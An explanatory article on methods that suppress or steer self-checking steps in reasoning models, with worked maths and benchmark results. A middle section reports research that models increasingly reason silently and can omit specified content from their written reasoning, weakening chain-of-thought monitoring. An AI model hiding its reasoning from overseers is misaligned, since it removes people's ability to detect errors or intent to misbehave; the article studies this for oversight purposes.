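# Suppressing and steering reasoning steps in language models at test time

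## How reasoning models work and where their generation can be changed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Test-time methods change that chain of thought while the model is writing a response, without changing its trained weights. Reasoning models often recheck results they already have, which uses additional tokens, and most of these methods target this behaviour.

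Some methods forbid certain words or cut checks short. Others end the reasoning early, shift the model's internal activations or write sentences into its text. Whether these methods are worth using depends on how much the checks help keep the answer correct. Most experiments on that question use mathematics problems and open models released in 2025, whose weights anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and QwQ-32B (32 billion weights). These models are older than the closed models sold in December 2026, and results on them may not carry over.

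### From tokens to a reasoning trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often more than 100,000. At each step the model passes the whole text so far through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. From the final activation of the latest token the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

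*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice of token more random. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose that only three tokens have a real chance of coming next: "So" with a logit of 2.0, "Wait" with 1.5 and "Then" with 0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 55%, 33% and 12%. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "Wait" lowers its probability to 15%. Setting that logit to a very large negative number lowers it to zero, and "So" rises to 82% and "Then" to 18%. The lost probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. Forbidding a word therefore makes the model continue with another likely token, which may be a synonym.

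Because sampling is random, a model can give a different response to the same problem each time. A rollout is one complete sampled response to a problem. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the sequence so far, so the computation is the same whether the model sampled an earlier token or someone else inserted it.

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, then a final answer. In the usual format, described by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, one marker opens the trace and another closes it. The trace can be very long. In their tests, QwQ-32B wrote an average of 15,240 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition.

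Much of this length comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct final answers. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that models reflect only sporadically before this training and far more often after it. Wang and colleagues argue that the training does not teach a model when reflection is necessary. Some of the smaller open models are distilled models, which learned their style by imitating the reasoning traces of a stronger model.

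### Rechecks and rethinks

A reflection is a step in which the model evaluates or revises its own reasoning. Long and colleagues divide reflections into two kinds. A recheck, also called self-verification, tests a result already stated in the trace. A rethink changes the strategy or the reading of the problem. They call a recheck corrective if it finds an error and replaces the result, and confirmatory if it leaves the result unchanged.

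All of these appear in the following invented trace for the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5?"

| Text of the trace | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| List them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20... | Ordinary step |
| This will take long. Alternatively, I can add the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 and subtract the ones I counted twice. | Rethink |
| Multiples of 3: 100 ÷ 3 = 33.3, so 33. | Ordinary step |
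| Let me check. 3 × 33 = 99 and 3 × 34 = 102. Yes, 33. | Confirmatory recheck |
| Multiples of 5: 20. Multiples of 15: 100 ÷ 15 = 6.7, so 7. | Ordinary step, with an error |
| Wait, 15 × 7 = 105, which is over 100. So it is 6. | Corrective recheck |
| 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | Candidate answer |

A candidate answer is a final answer that appears inside the trace before the model stops reasoning. Removing the confirmatory recheck would shorten the trace by a line and leave the answer at 47, while removing the corrective recheck would change the answer to 46, which is wrong.

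A program watching this trace has to act at "Let me check" or "Wait", before the check has produced a result. These openings, called reflection words, are weak evidence of what follows, since "Wait" could also have opened the confirmatory recheck. Suppression, meaning any intervention during generation that makes a chosen kind of step less likely or cuts it short, therefore always risks losing a check that would have found an error. The risk looks worth taking because most rechecks turn out to be confirmatory.

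The labels are judgements. Long and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, classify the steps. They told it to count a step as a reflection only if the step explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, and they let it leave ambiguous cases unclassified. Under a looser rule, more steps in the same text would count as reflections.

Overthinking means continuing to reason when the extra text does not improve the answer, as when a model reaches 47 and then recounts the multiples of 3 for another page. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more narrowly, for redundant reasoning that makes performance worse. Underthinking means stopping, or abandoning a line of reasoning, too soon to reach the right answer. A method that suppresses reasoning to prevent overthinking can easily cause underthinking.

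### Five places to intervene

A reasoning trace can be changed at five points without changing the model's weights, and each point requires a different kind of access.

- The prompt. A user can ask for brief reasoning or for no double-checking. Every customer can do this, but nothing guarantees that the model will comply.
- The logits. A program lowers the scores of chosen tokens before each draw, as with "Wait" in the example above. The program must sit between the last layer and the draw, unless the provider offers a setting that does the same job.
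- The activations. A program adds a steering vector to the activations at some layer, or subtracts it, to make a behaviour more or less frequent. Hu and colleagues collect several studies that found such directions for reflection. This needs the weights and control of the code that runs them.
- Inserted text. A program pauses the generation, writes a sentence into the trace and lets the model continue from there. It needs an interface that accepts an edited trace and resumes from it.
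- The decision to stop. A program writes the closing marker itself, and the model goes on to its final answer. The access is the same as for inserted text, but the effect is blunter. An inserted sentence can target a single recheck, whereas stopping removes everything that would have followed, rethinks included.

Methods that select among checks also need access to the raw trace, the next-token probabilities or the activations while the model is generating. All of these are available when running an open model on one's own hardware, but customers of closed models get much less.

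Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current developer documentation for its Claude models, rules out nearly everything on the list. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Recent Claude models return an error if a request changes the temperature or related sampling settings, or if it supplies the opening of the response (prefilling). When a customer sends the latest reasoning back to continue a task, it has to be complete and unedited.

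The remaining controls are an effort setting, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance, and a strict limit on total tokens. On several models, including Claude Fable 5.2, customers cannot turn reasoning off.

OpenAI likewise hides the reasoning tokens, bills for them and offers summaries on request. Its customers can choose an effort level and cap the output. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature settings and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on.

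That guide doesn't mention the logit_bias parameter, which could be used to forbid "Wait". Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its own cloud, explains that the parameter adds a chosen number to a token's logit before sampling, and that −100 should in effect ban the token. But Microsoft lists it as unsupported for an older generation of OpenAI reasoning models, from o1 to o4-mini.

OpenAI lets customers send GPT-6 a further instruction while it is working. This is similar to inserting text into the model's reasoning trace, but the instruction arrives as a user message and does not become part of the trace.

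A token limit is a poor way to control when reasoning stops, because it covers the reasoning and the answer together. A response can hit the limit before any answer appears. OpenAI warns that customers may then pay for reasoning without receiving a visible answer, and it suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

Prompting has also become a weaker control in at least one case. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that customers could usually get Claude Fable 5.1 to skip its reasoning by asking for a direct answer in the prompt. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2, the same request had no such effect at medium effort or above. Anthropic still says prompts can change how often the model reasons, but advises customers to set the effort level first and add prompt guidance only if that fails.

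So only these two companies, not outside researchers, can run the finer methods on their current reasoning models. Other providers may have different rules.

### Measuring what an intervention does

Experimenters usually report accuracy on a single attempt (often written Pass@1), which is the share of rollouts that end in the right answer, and the average number of tokens per rollout.

Accuracy depends partly on rollout length because experiments set a maximum length. Wang and colleagues stopped every rollout at 32,768 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. A method can therefore raise accuracy without improving the reasoning, because more rollouts finish within the limit.

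A method that saves tokens can still make the user wait longer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the response takes 200 seconds. Cutting 10% of the tokens would reduce that to 180 seconds, but if the method's monitoring adds 3 milliseconds per token, the remaining 9,000 tokens take 207 seconds. Long and colleagues, for instance, run a small classifier alongside the main model to detect rechecks, and look up similar past cases when it finds one. They expect the overhead to be small, but they report their main results in tokens, not seconds.

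Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, recur in this literature:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard competition for school students with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer.
- AMC, the American Mathematics Competitions, is the easier stage before it. Experimenters mostly use problems from 2023.
- MATH500 is a selection of 500 competition problems from a larger collection called MATH, and most are easier than AIME problems.
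- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists at graduate level.

In one run through 30 AIME problems, each problem is worth 100 ÷ 30 = 3.3 points, so a method that lowers the score by about three points may have changed only one answer. Chance typically moves the score by more than that. If a model solves 70% of problems of this type, the standard error of a single run (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points.

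Experimenters therefore average over several runs, which removes only part of the error. If the model had the same 70% chance of solving every problem, five runs would cut the error to 3.7 points. If it always solved some problems and always failed the others, every run would give the same score, and the error would stay at 8.4 points because the test would still have only 30 problems. Real tests fall somewhere between these cases. When Wang and colleagues forbade a list of reflection words, QwQ-32B's average accuracy on AIME 2024 over five runs fell from 73.33% to 71.33%, or from 110 right answers out of 150 to 107.

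Comparing a method with its baseline on the same problems removes some of this noise, because a hard problem is hard in both conditions. But the comparison can't reveal damage to a kind of check that none of the 30 problems requires. MATH500 is better in this respect, with each problem worth 0.2 points, but it has become too easy. Long and colleagues measured QwQ-32B at 97% there without any intervention, so there is almost no room to detect improvement, though plenty to detect harm.

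## What checks do in a reasoning trace

The case for suppressing rechecks depends on how rarely they find an error. Long and colleagues estimated this by auditing rollouts from four open models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500.

### How often a recheck finds an error

The researchers split each trace into steps at its line breaks. They used GPT-5 to identify reflections one step at a time, then to classify them by type using the surrounding text.

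Reflections often made up close to a third of all steps, or more. All four models reflected most on MATH500, even though its problems are easier. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks accounted for 40–58% of reflections, with the larger shares on AMC and MATH500. About 85–95% of its rechecks confirmed an earlier result, on both hard and easy benchmarks. As a rough guide, if a third of steps are reflections, half of reflections are rechecks, and a tenth of rechecks correct an earlier result, then one step in 60 is a correction.

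A human expert then classified 1,000 randomly chosen reflections and counted 54 corrective rechecks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 518 rethinks. Of the 482 rechecks, 11% were corrective. GPT-5 had given the same label in 88.7% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements (89 of 113) were steps that GPT-5 had not classified. GPT-5 labeled only one of the 54 corrective rechecks as confirmatory.

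GPT-5 applied the definitions reliably, but under those definitions "confirmatory" rechecks can include ones that missed an error or added a new one. GPT-5's instructions did not use the words "corrective" and "confirmatory". Under its instructions, a recheck was successful only if the earlier result was wrong and the check replaced it with a right one without adding a new error. Every other recheck counted as unsuccessful, and the audit reports these as confirmatory.

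| Result before the check | Result after the check | What happened | GPT-5's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | The check confirmed a right result | Unsuccessful |
| Right | Wrong | The check spoiled a right result | Unsuccessful |
| Wrong | Unchanged | The check missed the error | Unsuccessful |
| Wrong | Wrong in a new way | The check replaced one error with another | Unsuccessful |
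| Wrong | Right | The check repaired the error | Successful |

Suppose a model counts 7 multiples of 15 up to 100, when there are only 6, then checks the division and gets 7 again. Under these instructions, that check gets the same label as one that correctly confirms a right answer. The 85–95% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rechecks that confirmed something true. Removing a check that missed an error does no harm, and removing one that changed a right result to a wrong one helps. But without separate counts for right and wrong results, the audit can't show whether corrections are rare because the models seldom make errors or because their checks seldom find them.

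The corrective rate also varies with the material. For their suppression method, the same researchers collected about 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems, and GPT-5 judged roughly 30% of them necessary. That is well above 5–15%, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because GPT-5 was judging whole passages rather than single steps.

### What explicit corrections achieve

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a result after a model corrects it. They turned each trace into a graph whose nodes are sentences or parts of sentences, each with one of eight labels such as reasoning, planning or reflection. Links run from earlier steps to later ones, and each has one of 14 labels. One label marks the start of a check on an earlier step, and another marks a step that contradicts or corrects an earlier one.

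Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, two working separately on each, and agreed closely. Google's Gemini models then annotated 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps. These traces came from five models, three of them reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b). Each model answered 30 AIME 2024 problems, 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 24 debating questions. A Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was logically correct.

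Lee and colleagues distinguish local verification, where a model checks a result partway through its reasoning, from global verification, where it checks a complete solution after reaching an answer. They counted an average of 19.1 local checks and 6.1 global checks per trace. When local checks led to explicit corrections, 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of their replacements.

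A gain of 20 points is large, but the starting figure is odd, since it means models mostly "corrected" steps that were already right. At most 36 of every 100 corrections can have repaired an error. Repairs outnumbered new errors by 20 per 100, so between 20 and 36 corrections repaired an error and between 0 and 16 introduced one. The rest replaced one correct step with another, or one wrong step with another.

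Only 20% of these corrections contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. This fits a broader pattern in the same work, where 79.6% of the reasoning models' wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and the remaining 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

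These figures depend on the links between steps, which were the hardest part to annotate automatically. The best Gemini model scored 0.65 for links against the human annotations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.87 when the researchers edited 30 of the automatic annotations, but this is an easier test because they started from those annotations rather than from scratch.

The two studies do not conflict, because Long and colleagues measured how often a recheck corrects something, while Lee and colleagues measured how much a correction helps when one occurs.

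### Why "mostly confirmatory" does not mean "dispensable"

Three quantities determine whether a check makes a step more likely to be right. Let *q* be the chance that the step is wrong, *r* the chance that the check repairs a wrong step, and *f* the chance that it spoils a right one. The net gain per check is

*q*·*r* − (1 − *q*)·*f*

If a model checks 1,000 steps with *q* = 10%, *r* = 60% and *f* = 1%, the checks repair 60 of the 100 wrong steps, miss the other 40, and spoil 9 of the 900 right ones. This cuts the number of wrong steps from 100 to 49, an average gain of 5.1 percentage points per check. Yet by the audit's rules, 940 of the checks (94%) would count as confirmatory, near the top of the range Long and colleagues found. A high confirmatory share mostly reflects how often the model was right before checking.

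If the steps are easier, with *q* = 1% and the other values unchanged, the gain becomes 0.006 − 0.0099 = −0.0039, so the checks do slight harm as well as using tokens. The break-even point is *q* = *f* / (*r* + *f*), which is 1.6% here. A good suppression method therefore has to estimate how likely each step is to be wrong, rather than use one average for all checks. The audit gives only the product *q*·*r*, which is about 0.11 in the human sample.

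Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved how good a check must be to help at all. In their simplified task, a model has to get *n* steps right in a row. It accepts or rejects each step, and after a rejection it tries again from the same point. Once it accepts a wrong step, it can no longer reach the right answer. The miss rate *m* is the chance of accepting a wrong step, and the false-alarm rate *a* is the chance of rejecting a right one.

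Yu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited retries, checking never lowers accuracy if and only if *m* + *a* ≤ 1. If the sum is below 1, checking raises accuracy. A check that accepts or rejects at random has a sum of exactly 1, so any check better than guessing helps.

A version with a single retry shows where the condition comes from. A wrong step becomes right if the model rejects it and then succeeds, so *r* = (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*). A right step becomes wrong if the model rejects it and then fails, so *f* = *a*·*q*. Putting both into the net-gain formula gives

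*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *m* − *a*)

which is positive exactly when *m* + *a* is below 1.

If a model can retry rejected steps without limit, even a poor check can improve its accuracy substantially. Without checking, a model that has a 90% chance of getting each of 20 steps right reaches the right answer in 0.9²⁰ = 12% of attempts. A check that misses half of all errors and rejects 5% of right steps raises the chance that an accepted step is right to 0.855 ÷ (0.855 + 0.05) = 94.5%, and the chance of a right answer to 32%. The model generates about 22 steps, including retries, to get 20 accepted.

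Swapping the two error rates, so that the check catches 95% of errors but rejects half of all correct steps, raises accuracy to 80%. However, the model then needs 44 tries on average, and it would almost never finish if a token limit stopped it after 30 tries. Yu and colleagues therefore consider false alarms the more damaging error in practice.

Yu and colleagues studied checking in tiny transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles without using natural language. Checking raised accuracy on the harder problems, except in the smallest networks. Reinforcement learning then lowered the false-alarm rate but raised the miss rate, so the networks became more likely to approve their own steps. Yu and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to large reasoning models. If they do, reinforcement learning would raise the share of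 those models' checks that confirm a step without making the checks any better.

The theorem also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But a rejected attempt is a sign that the model handles this kind of step badly, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too. Yu and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate then has to meet a stricter limit.

Suppose a trace contains 20 rechecks, each with an 11% chance of correcting something. If the rechecks were independent, the chance of no correction would be 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10, so removing all of them would take at least one correction out of about 90% of such traces.

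But rechecks are probably not independent. If one check misses an error, the next check of the same result may miss it for the same reason, since the same model generates both the error and the checks, and the mistaken text is still in its context. Errors are also concentrated in hard problems. In an extreme case, all corrections would fall in one trace out of five, and 55% of the rechecks in those traces would be corrective. The averages would still be 11% of rechecks and 2.2 corrections per trace, but only about 20% of traces would contain any corrections.

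The harm from suppressing checks lies somewhere between these cases. If it is heavily concentrated in difficult traces, a method that could detect those traces and leave them unchanged would avoid much of it, but a test on a few dozen problems could miss most of the harm.

### What sets off a check

The audit found that models reflected more on easier problems, with the most reflection on MATH500. We would expect the opposite if models rechecked mainly where they were likely to be wrong. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The First Impression Problem*. They argue that a model forms a rough guess at the answer as soon as it reads the question, and reflects more when its later reasoning disagrees with that guess.

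To observe the model's guess, they closed the reasoning trace before it began, which made the model answer at once. They collected 64 of these guesses per question and measured how far they were from the answer the model gave after full reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on tasks including counting letters in words, logic puzzles and AIME problems. On letter counting in Chinese, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, responses were 21–43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the answer.

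Dang and colleagues point out that the reasoning up to the first answer was about equally long whether the guess was near or far, and that the extra length came afterwards. This counts against the possibility that harder questions produced both the worse guesses and the longer responses.

In one experiment with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Dang and colleagues also intervened directly, deleting the question from the prompt as soon as the trace contained an answer. The text after that point shrank by between 31% and 53.5%, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the other tasks, from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. Those gains are one and three problems out of 30, so they are weak evidence of improvement. Dang and colleagues attribute them largely to responses that would otherwise have got stuck repeating the same text.

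Deleting the question removes a reminder of the early guess, but it also removes the wording the model would need to test its answer against the conditions of the problem. Either change could shorten the trace.

Their other experiment avoids this difficulty. They trained the model on statements that gave an answer to a letter-counting question, then asked it that question. The controls were trained on similar statements about other questions. After training on a wrong answer, the model averaged 455 tokens with 83.4% accuracy, while the control averaged 356 tokens with 89.5% accuracy. After training on the right answer, the model averaged 412 tokens with 76.6% accuracy, while the control averaged 601 tokens with 67.0% accuracy. This is good evidence that the guess affects the amount of reasoning, at least in letter counting.

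Disagreement with a guess is a good reason to check only if the guess is likely to be right. On the Chinese letter-counting task, the most common of DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers was right 56% of the time. On AIME 2024, the figure was 3% for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for the other two models, so a conflict between guess and reasoning is almost no help in finding which steps are wrong. Checks triggered by such conflicts fall on steps where *q* is no higher than usual, which makes them good candidates for suppression. Not every check is triggered by a conflict, since the models also reflected when guess and answer agreed, although they did so less.

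### Checks that the model does not write down

The model performs a crude check, without writing it out, when it compares a result with an early guess. Dang and colleagues found that the activations for the question's tokens were closely related to the model's immediate answers, so the guess exists inside the model even if it never appears in the trace. Suppressing the visible recheck may therefore leave some checking in place.

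How much a written check matters depends on how well the model can reason without writing, and this ability has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

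凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a wider set of tasks, finds that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take probably 15–40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

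OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in model architecture. Both are ordinary ways of improving a model, so the trend is likely to continue.

A model that can solve such problems silently can plausibly recheck a line of arithmetic silently too. AISI's test does not show whether it does, because the test measured which problems the model solved, not how it solved them. But the possibility makes every suppression experiment harder to interpret. If accuracy does not fall after a method removes the visible checks, either the checks were redundant or the model did the same checks in its activations. Redundancy is the more likely explanation for the open models of 2025, which could probably do much less without writing. Silent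 checking is harder to rule out for a model like GPT-6 Astra, and suppression might reduce its accuracy less than the older results suggest.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. So a new model told not to double-check may still do some checking without writing it down.

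### What a human reader loses

Silent checking may protect the answer, but it doesn't help anyone who reads the trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gives people a rare but fragile chance to spot an AI system's intent to misbehave, and they ask developers to consider how design decisions affect that chance. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

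A recheck shows which results the model tested and, if it corrects one, where the reasoning went wrong. Removing rechecks of arithmetic probably does little to hide bad intent, but it matters more for finding ordinary errors, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists among the things an overseer may need to detect.

A model's comments on its own work also indicate how likely a step is to be correct. In the mathematics and science traces that Lee and colleagues studied, the three reasoning models were right in 78.1% of the steps they commented on positively, 66.2% of those they expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those they judged negatively. A reader with limited time could use these comments to decide which steps to check, though almost half of the criticised steps were correct. Methods that forbid "Wait" or cut checks short remove many of these comments, but they also shorten the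 trace, which helps the reader when the original runs to 15,000 tokens.

Methods that insert text can also mislead readers. Long and colleagues suppress a recheck by writing into the trace that the result needs no further checking. This looks like the model's own assessment, but a program added it based on similar cases, and nobody has checked the result itself. Anyone who keeps such traces for review would need a record of which sentences the program wrote.

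## Suppressing checks according to the model's own confidence

A simple way to suppress checks is to forbid a fixed list of reflection words throughout the trace, as Wang and colleagues did with a method they call NoWait. Such a ban blocks "Wait" whether the model is in the middle of a difficult derivation or has already confirmed its answer five times. A selective method needs a running estimate of which checks are worth keeping. Next-token probabilities are a convenient source for this estimate because the model already computes them. Two methods from 2025 use these probabilities, one to measure how certain the model is of its answer and the other to measure how likely it is to start a check.

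### Turning certainty into a chance of suppression

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, call their method CGRS. They posted it in August 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. The program does nothing until the model finishes a paragraph, and then follows these steps:

1. It appends "Final Answer:" and the opening of an answer box to a copy of the trace, and the model fills in the box. This probe yields a tentative answer but never enters the real trace.
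2. At each of the *n* tokens of the tentative answer, the program computes the entropy *H* of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log |*V*|, when all |*V*| tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.
3. It turns the average entropy into a certainty score between 0 and 1: *C* = 1 − (Σ *H*ᵢ / *n*) / log |*V*|
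4. It turns the certainty into a suppression probability, with a threshold δ of 0.9: *p* = max(0, (*C* − δ) / (1 − δ))
5. Until the next paragraph break, it makes a random draw before every token. With probability *p*, it sets the logits of "Wait", "But", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and their variants to a large negative number for that token.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solution to a MATH500 problem that asks for the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3, and so on. After a long multiplication, the model gets the denominator of an unsimplified fraction, and the probe gives *C* = 0.926. The suppression probability is then (0.926 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.26, so the program blocks reflection words at about one token in four.

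Without suppression, the model simplified the fraction to 243/625, wrote "Wait a second" and repeated the calculation. With suppression, it reached the same answer and stopped. But a *p* of 0.26 would let "Wait" through about three times out of four, so the result must have depended on luck or on later probes, whose scores Huang and colleagues do not give.

A certainty of 0.9 is also easier to reach than it sounds. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, log |*V*| is 11.9, so suppression begins once the average entropy falls below 1.19. A model that splits its probability evenly between three tokens at every position has an average entropy of log 3 = 1.10, which is low enough to trigger suppression.

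Averaging entropy over the answer's tokens makes the program even more likely to block checks when the answer is uncertain. Suppose the tentative answer has four tokens, and the model gives three of them a probability of 1 but splits the fourth evenly between two digits. The average entropy is 0.69 / 4 = 0.17, which gives *C* = 0.985 and *p* = 0.85. The program would block 85% of attempts to start a check, even though the model gives two different answers equal probability. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a similar probe to decide when to stop, takes the lowest token probability instead of an average, so a single uncertain digit is enough to produce a low score.

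### Testing whether timing matters

Huang and colleagues compared CGRS with versions that keep *p* fixed throughout the trace. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B three times on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, which makes 120 rollouts per row:

| Suppression probability | Accuracy | Right answers out of 120 | Average tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no intervention) | 87.5% | 105 | 5,861 | – |
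| 0.25 | 81.7% | 98 | 3,729 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 96 | 3,266 | 44% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 92 | 2,373 | 60% |
| Guided by certainty | 88.3% | 106 | 3,406 | 42% |

Accuracy falls each time the fixed blocking probability *p* increases, so some of the blocked reflections were useful. The guided version's responses are about as long as those with a fixed *p* between 0.25 and 0.5, but it gets eight to ten more answers right. All versions target the same words, so the difference must come from when they block them.

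The sample is small, however. If the 120 rollouts were independent, the gap of 8.3 points between the guided version and *p* = 0.5 would be about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 1 time in 13. The drop of 10.8 points from no suppression to full suppression is better supported, at 2.2 standard errors and with a steady decline in between. Both standard-error figures are rough because all the runs share the same 40 problems.

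Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, found a similar drop in accuracy from total suppression. When they suppressed the 17 words on NoWait's list in Qwen3-32B, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 14.4 points, or 13 answers out of 90. Across all seven of their benchmarks, it fell by only 2.7 points.

The evidence for timing suppression by the model's confidence is weaker than the evidence against indiscriminate suppression. AMC 2023 was the only one of four benchmarks on which CGRS beat the unmodified version of this model. Huang and colleagues had also compiled the list of blocked words from the same model's traces on AMC 2023 and one other benchmark. And a fixed *p* applies from the first token, when blocking "Alternatively" may keep the model from changing its approach, whereas CGRS tends to suppress more later, as certainty rises. A simple rule that starts suppression halfway through, or after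 the first candidate answer, might have done as well. Without that comparison, the test supports waiting before suppressing, but it doesn't show that entropy is the best guide to how long.

### What the averages hide

The main experiment covers seven models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, with three runs each. CGRS reduced token use by an average of 18.5% to 41.9%, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues compared it with four other methods. TALE puts a token budget in the prompt, and NoThinking prompts the model to skip its reasoning. Dynasor stops the reasoning when successive tentative answers agree, and DEER stops it when the model is confident enough in one tentative answer.

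Each cell gives the average accuracy over the four benchmarks, then the percentage of tokens saved:

| Model | No intervention | TALE | NoThinking | Dynasor | DEER | CGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | – | 56.7 / 74.8 | 70.4 / 23.8 | 68.0 / 43.0 | 72.5 / 38.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3 | 77.2 / 16.7 | 61.0 / 69.5 | 75.2 / 23.0 | 68.2 / 41.6 | 75.9 / 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 80.3 / 16.2 | 62.3 / 77.3 | 76.1 / 17.8 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 80.8 / 25.4 |
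| Qwen3-32B | 82.2 | 80.4 / 9.2 | 64.9 / 69.9 | 75.0 / 27.4 | 80.0 / 25.8 | 79.2 / 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 65.2 / 20.7 | 56.7 / 61.4 | 59.0 / 42.7 | 64.7 / 20.9 | 65.2 / 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.7 | 63.8 / 14.5 | 60.5 / 18.4 | 59.7 / 24.4 | 61.8 / 18.4 | 64.7 / 18.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.2 | 77.8 / 9.5 | 77.5 / −4.0 | 72.6 / 19.9 | 79.7 / 13.3 | 80.8 / 30.5 |

The TALE cell for Qwen3-4B is empty because the published accuracies duplicate those for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The DEER entry for R1-Distill-Llama-8B is calculated from the four benchmark scores because the printed averages do not match them.

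CGRS usually offers the best combination of savings and accuracy, and its lead is clearest on QwQ-32B. Huang and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B often keeps reflecting after the marker that closes its trace, so methods that work by ending the trace are ineffective on it. On Qwen3-32B, DEER saved fewer tokens than CGRS but lost less accuracy, so the choice is less obvious. TALE's prompt gave the model a budget equal to the length of CGRS's output, so TALE's small savings mostly show how loosely these models follow such budgets.

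The averages give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, CGRS lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 91.3% to 87.6%, a loss of about 55 correct answers out of 1,500. This drop is roughly three standard errors, so it is better established than the one-answer gain on AMC 2023. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond also fell, from 36.2% to 32.8%. The overall loss is 1.6 points when each benchmark has equal weight, but 3.2 points when each problem does.

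Qwen3-32B had the largest accuracy drop on any single benchmark, from 71.4% to 64.0% on GPQA Diamond. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 3 points on average, but most of that gain comes from nine more correct answers out of 90 on AIME 2024, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell by a point.

### The cost of probing

CGRS probes the model at every paragraph break, but Huang and colleagues don't report how long the probes take or how many tokens they contain. The software can reuse its stored computations for the trace so far, so most of the extra computation comes from generating the tentative answers.

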